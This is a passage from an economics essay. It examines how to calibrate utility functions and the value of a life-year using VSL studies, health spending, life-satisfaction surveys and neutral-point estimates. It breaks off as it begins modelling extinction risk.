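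The elasticity does change in the direction the theory predicts. As people get richer, v rises and 1/v shrinks, so the elasticity should fall towards γ. A wage study by Kniesner and colleagues, which Hammitt and colleagues describe, found an elasticity of about 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers and 1.2 for the highest-paid tenth. If γ were the same for everyone, it could not be above 1.2.

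### Following one country as it gets richer

Growth models depend on how VSL changes over time, and the few studies that follow one population tend to find a faster rise. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) ran the same wage regression on five American censuses, matching full-time male workers with the death rate in their industry. For men aged 18 to 30 with a high-school education, VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4.3 million and $5.3 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. The implied elasticity of VSL with respect to national income per person is 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage regression.

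The 2.17 implied by a γ of 2 is slightly above both 95 percent confidence intervals, which run from 0.9 to 2.1 and from 1.3 to 2.1. But each interval comes from only five data points, and in 1960 the wage premium for danger was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Accounting for the fall in average workplace risk raises both estimates to just over 2, and leaving out 1980, when official reporting of accidents had changed, lowers them to 1.3 and 1.6.

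Costa and Kahn argue that VSL rose at least as fast as they estimate. Nonfatal injuries were more common in 1940, for instance, so their regression probably overstates VSL more in the early years by counting pay for those injuries as pay for the risk of death. However, part of the rise in VSL comes from longer lives. A 25-year-old man had 42.5 years left on average in 1940 and 47.4 in 1980, and without those added years, the elasticity would be roughly 0.1 lower.

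VSL grew even faster in Taiwan, where Hammitt and colleagues found that it increased fivefold between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and GDP per person rose about two and a half times. Attributing the whole increase to income gives an income elasticity between 2 and 5. However, a worker's measured VSL depends on which jobs are available and which one he picks, and both changed as Taiwan developed. Hammitt and colleagues therefore estimated a VSL for each worker from the wages on offer that year and related it to his household's income, education and other characteristics. This lowered the elasticity to between 0.65 and 0.91.

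The correction matters for the case for a high γ because in 2007 Hall and Jones cited two studies as evidence that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. One was an early version of the Taiwan study, and the other was Costa and Kahn's, which Hammitt and colleagues think may have the same problem.

Repeated surveys also give conflicting results. In Chengdu, China, surveys in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3, while two surveys five years apart in the Czech Republic imply 0.77. The OECD's estimate from changes within countries is 1.6, but its confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8. The organisation recommends an elasticity of 1 across countries and over time, and suggests also trying 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

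The next table translates these elasticities into a curvature and an intercept, assuming that v is 6 today and today's consumption is the unit.

| Income elasticity | Where it comes from | Implied γ | Implied ū |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Viscusi and Aldy | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | OECD recommendation | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Costa and Kahn, lower estimate | 1.33 | 9 |
| 1.7 | Costa and Kahn, higher estimate | 1.53 | 7.9 |
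| 2.17 | Calibration with γ at 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3.0 | Chengdu surveys | 2.83 | 6.5 |

An elasticity of 1.5 would also put the consumption floor at 1/27 of the American average, or about $1,500 a year, instead of $5,700. Overall, the VSL evidence favours a γ between 0.8 and 1.5 over one of 2, and gives little support to a γ of 3.

### Choosing between consumption and a longer life

Health spending is another way to test the calibration, because it is the largest sum that societies pay to postpone death. In Hall and Jones's simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between health care, h, and all other consumption, c. Spending more on health raises her life expectancy, f(h), but leaves less to consume each year. She picks the split that maximises f(h)·u(c).

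At the best split, moving a dollar from one use to the other no longer helps. If η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent, this condition is

h/c = η × v

If v is 6 and η is 0.03, health spending should be 18 percent of other consumption, or about 15 percent of total consumption. When consumption grows, v rises, and γ determines how fast. But each extra dollar of health care tends to buy less additional life, so η may fall. The last column of the table assumes that η falls by a fifth.

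| Curvature γ | Best health share today | After other consumption doubles, same η | After other consumption doubles, lower η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 43% | 38% |

With γ at 2, the value of a life-year grows so much faster than income that the health share rises despite the weaker returns. With logarithmic utility, v grows slowly, and a modest decline in η is enough to make the share fall. Hall and Jones give the intuition by asking whether someone already rich would prefer a third car or another year of life.

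Their full model includes people of every age and uses separate estimates of how well health spending works at each age. They assume that better medical technology and higher spending together explain two-thirds of the fall in deaths other than accidents and homicides since 1950. They find that extra spending benefits young children and middle-aged people much more than the very old. Income per person grows by 2.31 percent a year.

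With γ at 2, the best health share keeps rising from 1950 to 2050. The 2050 share exceeds 30 percent in most of the simulations and ranges from 23 to 45 percent across all of them. With γ at 1.01, the share gradually falls to 23 percent in 2050, so it would have been higher than that in 1950, when Americans actually spent 5.2 percent. The actual share had risen to 15.4 percent by 2000, so near-logarithmic utility gets both the level and the direction wrong, at least if Americans were spending roughly the right amount.

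The model's optimal level of health spending depends heavily on the VSL. With Hall and Jones's preferred VSL of $3 million, it roughly matches what Americans spent at most ages in 2000, although its optimal spending on young children is much higher. A VSL of $5 million raises the optimal share of income spent on health in 2000 to 28 percent, nearly twice the actual figure. Today's official VSLs are much higher still, even after adjusting for inflation. Hall and Jones deliberately chose a VSL near the bottom of the published range, so the match in 2000 is weak evidence that their calibration is right.

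The mismatch at higher VSLs could mean that Americans spend far too little on health, that the VSL is too high, or that extra care saves fewer lives than the model assumes. Hall and Jones estimate that in 2000 it cost about $1.9 million to save the life of someone in their early 40s through more health spending, and $39,000 to save a year of life for someone in their early 50s. If people valued that year at $250,000, the benefit of spending more would far exceed the cost. Attributing half of the fall in deaths to medicine, instead of two-thirds, raises the cost of saving a life in the early 40s only to $2.5 million.

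Ketcham and colleagues later found that $1,000 of care cut older Americans' risk of death by 0.19 percentage points, which implies a cost of about $530,000 per life saved. Hall and Jones's estimates are $790,000 to $880,000 for people in their 60s and early 70s. Because the later study also finds high returns to health spending, those returns are not just a product of Hall and Jones's assumptions.

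### What else could explain the rise in health spending

In the official US accounts, health spending rose from about 13 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 17 percent in 2010, but was below 18 percent in 2023. Hall and Jones divide by consumption plus government purchases, which is smaller than GDP, so their share is higher, at about 20 percent in 2023. On this measure, the share has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 2000, the same pace as in the previous half-century. Reaching 30 percent by 2050 would require almost twice that pace. The slowdown since 2010, while incomes kept growing, is evidence against the upper end of their projections.

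American insurance is an alternative explanation for the long rise in the health share, but it can't explain all of it. Patients who pay only part of the bill have little reason to refuse expensive care. However, the share also rose in countries that pay for health care in very different ways. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2011, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2016) reports a rise between 1970 and 2006 in all 19 OECD countries with figures for both years.

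Many health economists instead emphasise technology, since hospitals now offer costly treatments that didn't exist in 1950. Hall and Jones reply that people had to choose to develop and pay for those treatments, and that a rising value of life would explain both choices. Jones estimates that health's share of research spending rose from 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007. This fits their argument, but researchers could also have turned to health because biology offered better opportunities.

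Health care could also take up more of the budget because it became more expensive relative to other things. Nurses' wages have to keep up with wages in factories, where machines raise output per worker much faster than in nursing. However, Jones cites several studies in which the price of treating a given illness fell relative to other prices once researchers accounted for better results. For heart attacks, it fell by 1.1 percent a year between 1983 and 1994.

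The strongest evidence against Hall and Jones is that, within the United States, individuals' health spending rises less than proportionally with their income, whereas the model needs it to rise more than proportionally. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the true effect, because a rich and a poor person on the same plan can get similar care whatever they would choose to pay for themselves. They also mention that well-paid office workers seem to exercise more even though their time is worth more, which they take as a hint that richer people care more about their health.

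To avoid the problem of individual insurance plans, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied whole areas of the southern United States where oil prices had changed incomes. Hospital spending rose by only 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra income. Jones objects that these gains were temporary and local. People may not change their spending much after a windfall, and growth in one county's income has little effect on which treatments companies invent or which insurance plans they sell. Both objections are reasonable, but if we accept them, the evidence for the model comes mainly from national trends, in which income, technology and insurance all grew together.

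### When richer societies choose safety over growth

If γ is above 1, rising incomes should affect more than health spending. In *Life and Growth*, Jones asks whether a society that gets richer by taking deadly risks should eventually stop. In his simplest model, each generation chooses a growth rate g, and its chance of surviving to old age is e^(−δg), so faster growth kills more people. The best choice satisfies

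1 + g = 1/(δv)

where v is the life-year ratio in old age. As v rises, people choose slower growth.

If δ is 0.1, 10 percent growth over a generation brings a risk of death of about 1 percent. With γ at 2 and an intercept of 7, the present generation would choose 27 percent growth. Later generations would choose progressively less, and consumption would never exceed 1.6 times today's level. With logarithmic utility and an intercept of 6, the present generation would choose 55 percent growth, and growth would stop only when consumption reached about 55 times today's level. With γ at 0.5 and an intercept of zero, v would always be 2, and consumption would grow fivefold every generation.

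The result that growth stops completely depends on the model's assumptions. If the risk of death rises more than proportionally with growth, people choose ever slower growth, but consumption never reaches a ceiling. Jones also builds a more detailed model in which scientists can work either on new consumer goods or on saving lives. As people get richer, scientists move towards saving lives if γ is greater than 1 + β, where β is the percentage by which death rates fall when health spending rises by 1 percent.

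Between 1960 and 2007, death rates in the United States fell by 1.2 percent a year and health spending grew by 4.1 percent a year. Even if spending caused the whole decline, β would be only 0.29, so safety comes to dominate when γ is above about 1.3. Consumption then grows in the long run at only 33 to 79 percent of the rate it could have reached. Costa and Kahn's elasticities imply a γ of 1.3 to 1.5, close to this threshold, and most comparisons between people imply a γ below it. The standard calibration uses a γ of 2, which already implies that safety dominates.

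### Measuring the growth of utility from VSL

The tests so far assume that the utility function stays the same while people move along it. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, drop this assumption. Multiplying VSL by marginal utility gives back the utility of a person's remaining life. Nobody can observe marginal utility directly, but for someone who can borrow and save, it falls each year by the interest rate, i, minus the discount rate on utility, ρ. This gives

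growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no assumption about γ or ū. VSL growth and the interest rate can both be measured in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation, because inflation raises the two equally and cancels out. Trammell and Jones therefore don't need to decide how much of the change in prices reflects better products.

To apply the formula, they combine Costa and Kahn's VSL figures for 1940 to 1980 with the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024. On average, VSL grew by 6.0 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an interest rate of 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year and was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. If VSL instead grew in proportion to income, lifetime utility rose fivefold. Applying a fixed utility function to consumption growth gives only about a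 doubling.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the Treasury bill rate plus 1 percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a lower return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government that are safe and easy to sell. Each further percentage point lowers the annual growth rate of utility by 1 percentage point, which adds up over 84 years. The table uses the series in which VSL grows in proportion to income.

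| Interest rate | Lifetime utility today, relative to 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Treasury bill rate plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Treasury bill rate plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Trammell and Jones conclude that, at the highest rate, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940, which is very hard to believe. But a rate 2 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate is not extreme, and it nearly eliminates the gap with the conventional estimate. The treatment of risk is also unfinished, and some ways of including risk make utility growth negative.

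The gains are suspiciously uneven too. Lifetime utility grew by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 1.1 percent in the 1950s, then fell by 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2024. Taken literally, this fall means that Americans' lives are a fifth less valuable to them than in 1980. The more likely explanation is that the VSLs for 1980 and 2024 come from different methods and different groups of people. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, the blog post that introduced the approach, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from joining the two. He relies on the period from 1940 to 1980, for which Costa and Kahn used one method throughout. Even without 1940, and with no discounting, lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980.

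Trammell considers several other explanations for this increase. VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimated. Workers may have learned more about the dangers of jobs such as coal mining, or come to exaggerate them, and demanded higher pay without caring more about survival. Savers may also have feared another Depression, which never came, and accepted low returns for protection against it. In that case, marginal utility fell faster than one would infer from interest rates, and the formula overstates the growth of utility.

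People's view of death may also have changed. If fewer Americans expected to go to heaven, death would have seemed worse to them, which would raise ū even if life got no better. Trammell finds none of these explanations sufficient alone but thinks each may account for part of the increase.

### New goods and a fixed intercept

Trammell's preferred explanation is that new products have kept extra spending valuable. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed. A cheap antibiotic would have added a great deal to his life, whereas more of the goods already available would have added very little.

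GDP can miss this kind of progress. In one of Trammell and Jones's examples, an economy that produces only food grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Musicians' productivity grows by only 1 percent a year, and people gradually spend more of their income on concerts, so GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. GDP eventually becomes far lower than it would have been without string quartets, even though they make everyone better off.

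New goods can change both the upper limit on flow utility and the value of another dollar. Suppose flow utility today is 7 − 1/c, the usual calibration with γ = 2. The table shows three possibilities for flow utility once consumption has doubled. The curvature γ is still 2 in all three, so people would respond to financial risk in the same way.

| Utility function after consumption doubles | Flow utility (6 today) | Ceiling (7 today) | Value of a life-year in units of today's consumption (6 today) |
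|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 1/c, no new goods | 6.5 | 7 | 26 |
| 8 − 2/c | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 − 5/c | 6.5 | 9 | 5.2 |

In the middle row, new goods make people better off, but the value of a life-year rises much less than it would without them, because each dollar buys more of what people want. The income elasticity over this period is about 1.2, even though γ stays at 2. New goods could therefore reconcile the high curvature that economists find in financial choices with a VSL that grows roughly in line with income. They don't explain why VSL differs so little between rich and poor people living at the same time, since they can all buy the same products.

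In the bottom row, the value of a life-year falls even though people are richer and better off. Trammell raises this possibility to argue that economic growth won't necessarily make people more concerned about safety, although Hall and Jones's model and *Life and Growth* both predict that it will.

A fixed ū can still describe how people trade money against small risks today, because the VSL already reflects the goods they can buy. It is much less reliable for a large rise in consumption. With γ at 2, growth that only brings more of what already exists could raise an average American's flow utility by at most one-sixth. If new goods raised the ceiling on flow utility from 7 to 12, it could double, and a modeller could not tell from today's VSL or consumption which ceiling to use.

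## Calibrating from reported life satisfaction instead

A VSL is an indirect guide to how good life is, because it is inferred from what people pay for safety. Researchers can instead ask people directly about their lives, usually by having them rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. To turn these scores into a life-year ratio v, a modeller also needs the effect of income on satisfaction and a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead.

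### From a satisfaction score to v

Let s be a person's satisfaction score and s0 the neutral point. Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Treating income and consumption as the same for now,

s = a + β log c

Here β is the rise in satisfaction per unit of log income, and has nothing to do with the β in Usher's formula. One log unit multiplies income by 2.7, so doubling someone's income raises her score by 0.69β. If flow utility is proportional to the distance above the neutral point, then

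u(c) = k(s − s0)

and u′(c)c is kβ. Dividing one by the other gives

v = (s − s0)/β

The constant k cancels, so the modeller needs to know only that every point represents the same amount of wellbeing, not what that amount is.

Suppose someone reports a life satisfaction of 7, the neutral point is 2 and β is 0.7. A year of life is then worth 5 points, while consuming 1 percent more during that year adds 0.007 points. The year of life is therefore worth about 714 such increases. Each increase is 1 percent of a year's consumption, so v is about 7.1. If β is 0.35, extra consumption raises satisfaction half as much and v doubles.

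| Neutral point | v with β = 0.7 | v with β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The neutral point matters even more for less satisfied people. For someone who scores 5.5, raising the neutral point from 2 to 5 cuts v to one seventh of its original value.

This method implies logarithmic utility. A modeller who prefers a γ of 2 can still fit ū to the same v, but flow utility will no longer track reported satisfaction at other incomes.

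### How steeply satisfaction rises with income

*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) is the largest recent study, with answers from 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. The survey asked people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible (10). The average was 5.5 worldwide and 6.7 in high-income countries. Oparina and colleagues compare people within the same country and year and find a β of 0.40 to 0.46, depending on what else they hold constant.

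The slope is similar in poor and rich countries, at 0.37 in low-income countries and 0.45 in high-income ones. If γ were 2, someone ten times as rich would gain a tenth as much from the same percentage rise in income, so these data favour a γ close to 1. Logarithmic utility with a v of 10 gives an income elasticity of VSL of 1.1, the same as the OECD's estimate from comparing VSL studies. But when Oparina and colleagues pool the data worldwide, most people with household incomes above about $11,500 are more satisfied than a logarithmic fit predicts.

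Richer people may be more satisfied partly because satisfied people earn more. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) lists several studies that try to avoid this problem. Lindqvist and colleagues studied Swedes who had won large lottery prizes and found a lasting effect equivalent to a β of 0.35 to 0.50. Because winning was random, this is probably the best evidence on how money affects an individual's life satisfaction, though a jackpot may not have the same effect as a higher salary. Clark and colleagues followed British adults from age 34 to 42 and found a β of only 0.13. Fujiwara asked 282 British people to choose between options that differed in income and life satisfaction, and their choices implied a β of 1.96.

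The table applies these slopes to someone with a score of 6.7, the average in high-income countries.

| Evidence | β | v, neutral point 0 | v, neutral point 2 | v, neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults over time | 0.13 | 52 | 36 | 13 |
| Swedish lottery winners | 0.35–0.50 | 13–19 | 9–13 | 3.4–4.9 |
| People within high-income countries | 0.45 | 15 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Comparison of all countries | 0.75 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
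| Comparison of high-income countries | 1.20 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| British people's stated choices | 1.96 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

β would have to be 0.78 to reproduce Jones's v of 6 with a neutral point of 2. The lottery evidence instead implies a v of 9 to 13. With consumption of $56,000 a year over 40 years, the VSL would be roughly $21 million to $30 million, well above any official American figure.

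The slopes measure the effect of income on life satisfaction, but the formula uses the effect of consumption. If people save a larger share of their income as they get richer, so that 1 percent more income means only 0.8 percent more consumption, β per log unit of consumption is a quarter higher and v is a fifth lower.

### Why slopes differ within and between countries

Comparing countries gives a much steeper slope than comparing people within them, partly because surveys measure individual income badly. People misremember what their household earns, and a single year's income may be unusually high or low. These errors flatten the slope among individuals but largely cancel out in a national average. Murtin, Boarini and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond GDP*, found that values of longevity based on life satisfaction broadly agree with those from calibrated utility functions under certain conditions,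 including estimating the effect of income at the country level.

Another reason is that rich countries differ from poorer ones in more than income. Oparina and colleagues look at social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and corruption. In high-income countries with data on these, holding them constant cuts the slope from 1.14 to 0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The steeper slope is right to include better health and less corruption if economic growth produces them, but it overstates the effect of income if honest government makes a country both rich and satisfied. It also risks counting the benefit of longer life twice in a model where people already live longer as they get richer.

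In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) found that wellbeing was more closely associated with income rank than with absolute income in 80 percent of the 109 countries they studied. Growth cannot raise everyone's rank, so a slope estimated within a country may overstate how much growth improves wellbeing, and give too low a v for a model of economic growth.

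Evidence on whether growth raises life satisfaction in rich countries is inconclusive. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people but that countries don't necessarily become happier as they grow. Oparina and colleagues estimate a β of 1.21 from data on high-income countries over time, but the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 3. If β were zero, extra consumption would add nothing to satisfaction and v would be infinite.

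Studies that follow the same people over time find smaller effects. In British, Australian and German surveys, Oparina and colleagues report slopes between a quarter and a half of those found by comparing different people in the same surveys. Using these smaller slopes would multiply v by two to four. Following the same person removes the effect of a cheerful temperament, but it makes errors in reported income matter more and may miss the benefits of being permanently richer. The lottery estimates are better for an individual's decisions. No single slope is clearly right for a growth model, so it makes sense to try values from about 0.35 to 1.2.

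### Where people put the neutral point

In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collect the results of every neutral point survey they know of. Most of the surveys are small, and several are unpublished.

| What the survey asked | Sample | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
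| When life would stop being worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| How much lifespan to give up for a better life | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 |
| Which policies to choose, when some save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| When being alive is preferable to being dead | 35 people, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Which policies to choose, when some save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
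| When satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living another year | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The overall average is 2.82, but it combines answers to quite different questions. Without the last two rows, the average falls to 1.9. With a score of 6.7 and a β of 0.45, the Ghanaian and Kenyan answer gives a v of 13.6, while the highest answer gives 1.4.

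*Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023), a British pilot study, asked two of these questions. Seventy percent of respondents put the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction at exactly 5. But when asked at what level life would stop being worth living, 48 percent answered 0 and another 22 percent answered 1.

People may care about things that a satisfaction score leaves out. Someone could be disappointed with her career and marriage, yet enjoy most days and want to go on living. Samuelsson and colleagues also suggest that some respondents may have imagined a temporary low, or felt it was wrong to call a life not worth living. Respondents were asked to ignore the effects of their death on others, but a parent may find that hard to do. All but the first of these explanations imply that the reported neutral point is too low.

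The survey in the third row used time trade-offs, a method from health economics. If a person considers ten years in poor health as good as four years in full health, poor health has a value of 0.4 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The value is 0 if she considers the ten years in poor health no better or worse than dying at once, and negative if she would rather die. Peasgood and colleagues used this method to estimate a neutral point of 2, though their participants found the lowest satisfaction scores hard to imagine.

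Other trade-off experiments confirm that satisfaction affects how much people want extra years. In *Sick but satisfied*, people chose between a shorter life in full health and a longer one in worse health. They were more likely to choose the shorter life when the longer one was described as low in satisfaction.

A third way to find the neutral point is to ask people to go through their day and record whether their strongest feeling in each episode was pleasant or unpleasant. For a hedonist, who believes that wellbeing consists in happiness, life is neutral when good and bad feelings balance. If both are equally intense, this happens when half of waking time is unpleasant, so someone with four bad hours out of sixteen is well above neutral. The share of time is only a rough measure, because an hour of agony can outweigh several hours of mild pleasure. None of the results that Dupret and Plant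 collect comes from this method. They suggest that a hedonist should put the neutral point at 5 on a happiness scale, and that people who put it at 2 on a satisfaction scale may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy at that score.

### The conventions in official appraisal

British guidance on wellbeing measures benefits in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a one-point rise in life satisfaction for one person for one year. If saving someone's life gives her another 30 years at a score of 7, the benefit is 150 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 2 but only 60 with a neutral point of 5.

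The UK government's discussion paper assumes a neutral point of 1 and an average score of 8 for people with no health problems, so a year in full health is worth 7 WELLBYs. The Treasury already valued such a year at £70,158 in 2019 prices, which gives a low estimate of about £10,000 per WELLBY. The high estimate, £16,000, relies on Fujiwara's study of stated choices. The recommended value is £13,000.

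The discussion paper uses a neutral point of 1 instead of Peasgood and colleagues' 2 because only about 0.01 percent of people take their own lives, while many more report a satisfaction of 2 or less. But suicide rates are weak evidence, since people whose present satisfaction is below neutral may stay alive because they expect their lives to improve, worry about their families or are afraid of dying. Other researchers have used 0 or 5. A neutral point of 0 implies that even a life of constant agony could not be bad, while 5 implies that saving many of the world's poorest people would make them worse off.

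The official WELLBY can't provide an independent estimate of ū, because its low value comes from the Treasury's value of a life-year, which is itself based on people's willingness to pay for safety. Using the income evidence and a β of 0.35, the discussion paper calculates that one point of satisfaction for one year would be worth about £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a year of healthy life. The UK government rejected such figures partly because they were inconsistent with the values it already used, which is a practical reason to avoid them but doesn't show that they are wrong.

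### Whether the points are equal and people read the scale alike

The formula for v treats satisfaction scores as cardinal, meaning that a one-point difference represents the same amount of wellbeing for every person and at every point on the scale. *A Happy Probability* (2024) divides this assumption into linearity, which requires every step on the scale to be the same size, and comparability, which requires different people to use the scale in the same way.

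Linearity matters because β and s − s0 depend on different ranges of the scale. In rich countries, β mostly reflects differences among people who score above 5, but s − s0 also includes the steps from 5 down to the neutral point. If each step below 5 represents twice as much wellbeing as each step above it, the distance from 2 to 6.7 equals 7.7 of the steps above 5 instead of 4.7. With a β of 0.45, v then rises from 10 to 17.

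Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested linearity by asking 1,127 people in the US and the UK to position sliders so that the gaps between scores matched how they had understood the scale. They measured unevenness from 0, where all gaps are equal, to 1, where a single gap takes up the whole scale. Their preferred estimate of average unevenness is 0.17. Doubling the size of the steps below 5 gives an unevenness of 0.11, so it is not an extreme assumption. But people's scales were uneven in different ways, so some of the differences would cancel out in an average.

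Bond and Lang argued that stretching some parts of a scale and compressing others could reverse almost any finding from satisfaction surveys. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by reproducing more than 40,000 published estimates. Plausible distortions usually left the direction of an effect unchanged, but they could greatly change the size of one effect relative to another, such as the effect of unemployment compared with that of income. This is a problem for the calibration because v also depends on the relative size of two quantities on the scale.

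Even if people report satisfaction linearly, they may care more about avoiding a fall from 3 to 2 than one from 8 to 7. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 British people to evaluate uncertain satisfaction outcomes for themselves and others. Their answers showed inequality aversion, which suggests they gave more weight to points at the bottom of the scale. A model of choices under risk should include this extra weight, which would raise v for people near the top.

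People also disagree about what the ends of the scale mean. Samuelsson and colleagues found that 34 percent of respondents took a 10 to mean the most satisfied any human could be, while 42 percent took it to mean the most satisfied they could personally become. Respondents with higher scores also placed the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance higher on the scale, by about 0.2 points for each extra point of satisfaction.

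Some of these differences are harmless if s, s0 and β all come from the same people. If everyone in a group scores herself one point too high, s and s0 rise together and their difference stays the same. If everyone spreads her answers over twice as much of the scale, s − s0 and β both double and v doesn't change. But the differences can distort v when a modeller combines an American score with a neutral point from Kenya, or a slope from the ladder question with a neutral point from a satisfaction question. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) finds that the ladder and satisfaction questions rank countries differently, in ways that vary between surveys and have no simple explanation. No study has yet measured s, s0 and β together in a large sample, and one that did would clearly improve on the present evidence.

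### Satisfaction and VSL over a lifetime

Viscusi (2020) objects in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks* that happiness and VSL follow opposite paths over a lifetime. Happiness is typically high in youth, falls in middle age and recovers later, while VSL rises towards middle age and then declines. Viscusi concludes that happiness scores cannot replace VSL in estimating the benefits of reducing deadly risks, even just to rank them.

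The two patterns could in theory be compatible, because satisfaction describes a single year, while VSL also depends on income and remaining years of life.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Oparina and colleagues' estimates imply that, at a given income, satisfaction falls by about 0.6 points between the ages of 18 and 46. Remaining life expectancy also falls, from about 60 years to 34. Yet VSL more than doubles in the wage evidence, from $6.1 million to $14.3 million. If utility is logarithmic, there is no discounting and an 18-year-old is 5 points above neutral, consumption would have to be about four times as high at 46 as at 18 to explain the increase.

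Income also has its largest effect on satisfaction between 35 and 65, so β is highest when satisfaction is low. Both effects lower v in middle age. Viscusi is therefore right that satisfaction scores poorly predict how much people of different ages will pay for safety. But this doesn't show that the scores are a poor measure of wellbeing, because people may not pay for safety in proportion to how good their lives are. The age pattern of happiness may also be changing. Oparina and colleagues find that satisfaction is lowest at 69, rather than in middle age, and cite evidence that the pattern of unhappiness by age has been different since 2020.

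### Whether to use preferences or wellbeing

Suppose two people have the same income, are equally afraid of death, and would pay the same for a safer car, but one reports a life satisfaction of 8 and the other a 3. A calibration from VSL gives them the same flow utility. With a neutral point of 2, a calibration from satisfaction gives the first person six times as much as the second. The results differ because the VSL measures how strongly they prefer to stay alive, while the satisfaction score measures how well their lives are going.

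Legal scholars have debated which of the two should guide public policy. In *Well-Being Analysis vs. Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Buccafusco, Bronsteen and Masur (2012) argue that policies should be judged by their effects on wellbeing instead of by what people would pay. In the same journal, *The Benefits of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2013) defends willingness to pay as the theoretically appropriate measure of the benefits of safety.

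The best argument for using satisfaction is that people predict their own wellbeing badly. When the British participants chose between income and satisfaction, they acted as if income mattered about four to six times as much as it did for Swedish lottery winners. If they overestimate what money will do for them, they will spend too little on safety, and a ū based on their choices will be too low. But they may want money for reasons unrelated to their own satisfaction, such as helping their children or gaining status. In that case, their choices would not be mistakes, and a planner who corrected them would override what they care about.

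Using VSL to set ū does not favour the rich if the curvature of the utility function is right. Richer people can afford to pay more for the same protection, but the calibration multiplies VSL by marginal utility, which is lower for them, and this removes the effect of income. The common complaint that willingness to pay favours the rich is still a good objection to adding up dollars across people.

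Preferences are the better basis when the people at risk also bear the cost and understand what they are choosing. If residents would each pay up to $300 to remove a pollutant, charging them $500 because their satisfaction scores imply a higher ū would force them into a trade they would refuse. A VSL is also the right input for a model meant to predict how much safety people will buy.

Wellbeing is the better basis when people have no informed preference. Infants can't compare money with safety, and adults may know too little about a new hazard to have a considered view. Wellbeing is also the natural choice for a planner who aims to maximise it in total, even where people would choose something else for themselves. Such a planner should take the curvature γ from satisfaction data too, because combining a ū from satisfaction with a γ from financial choices produces a utility function that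 describes neither people's choices nor their wellbeing.

Satisfaction data don't remove preferences from the calculation, though, because most neutral-point surveys ask people when they would rather be dead. A hedonist can avoid this by setting the neutral point where pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance, but that would be near 5 on a 0–10 scale. If happiness scores and slopes resembled those for satisfaction, v in rich countries would be about 3.4 to 4.9 with the lottery slopes, no higher than most calibrations from VSL. The average person in a low-income country, who scores 4.5, would be better off dead by this standard, yet people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya put the point where life becomes worse than dying at only 0.56.

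## Treating extinction as everyone dying at once

The VSL comes from choices in which one person faces a small risk of death while everyone else lives on. To apply it to extinction, economists usually add up everyone's individual deaths and count no additional loss.

### Why population size cancels out

Suppose N people each have flow utility u(c) in every future year, and society discounts the future at a rate ρ. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones writes total welfare as

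W = N·u(c)/ρ

Death has a utility of zero, so a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers expected welfare to 0.9 × N·u(c)/ρ. Suppose instead that 10 percent of people are certain to die and the survivors' consumption stays the same. Then 0.9N people remain and welfare is 0.9N × u(c)/ρ, so the two disasters are equally bad.

Now suppose a technology raises consumption from c0 to c1 but carries a one-time extinction risk δ. The planner accepts it if

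(1 − δ)·N·u(c1)/ρ > N·u(c0)/ρ

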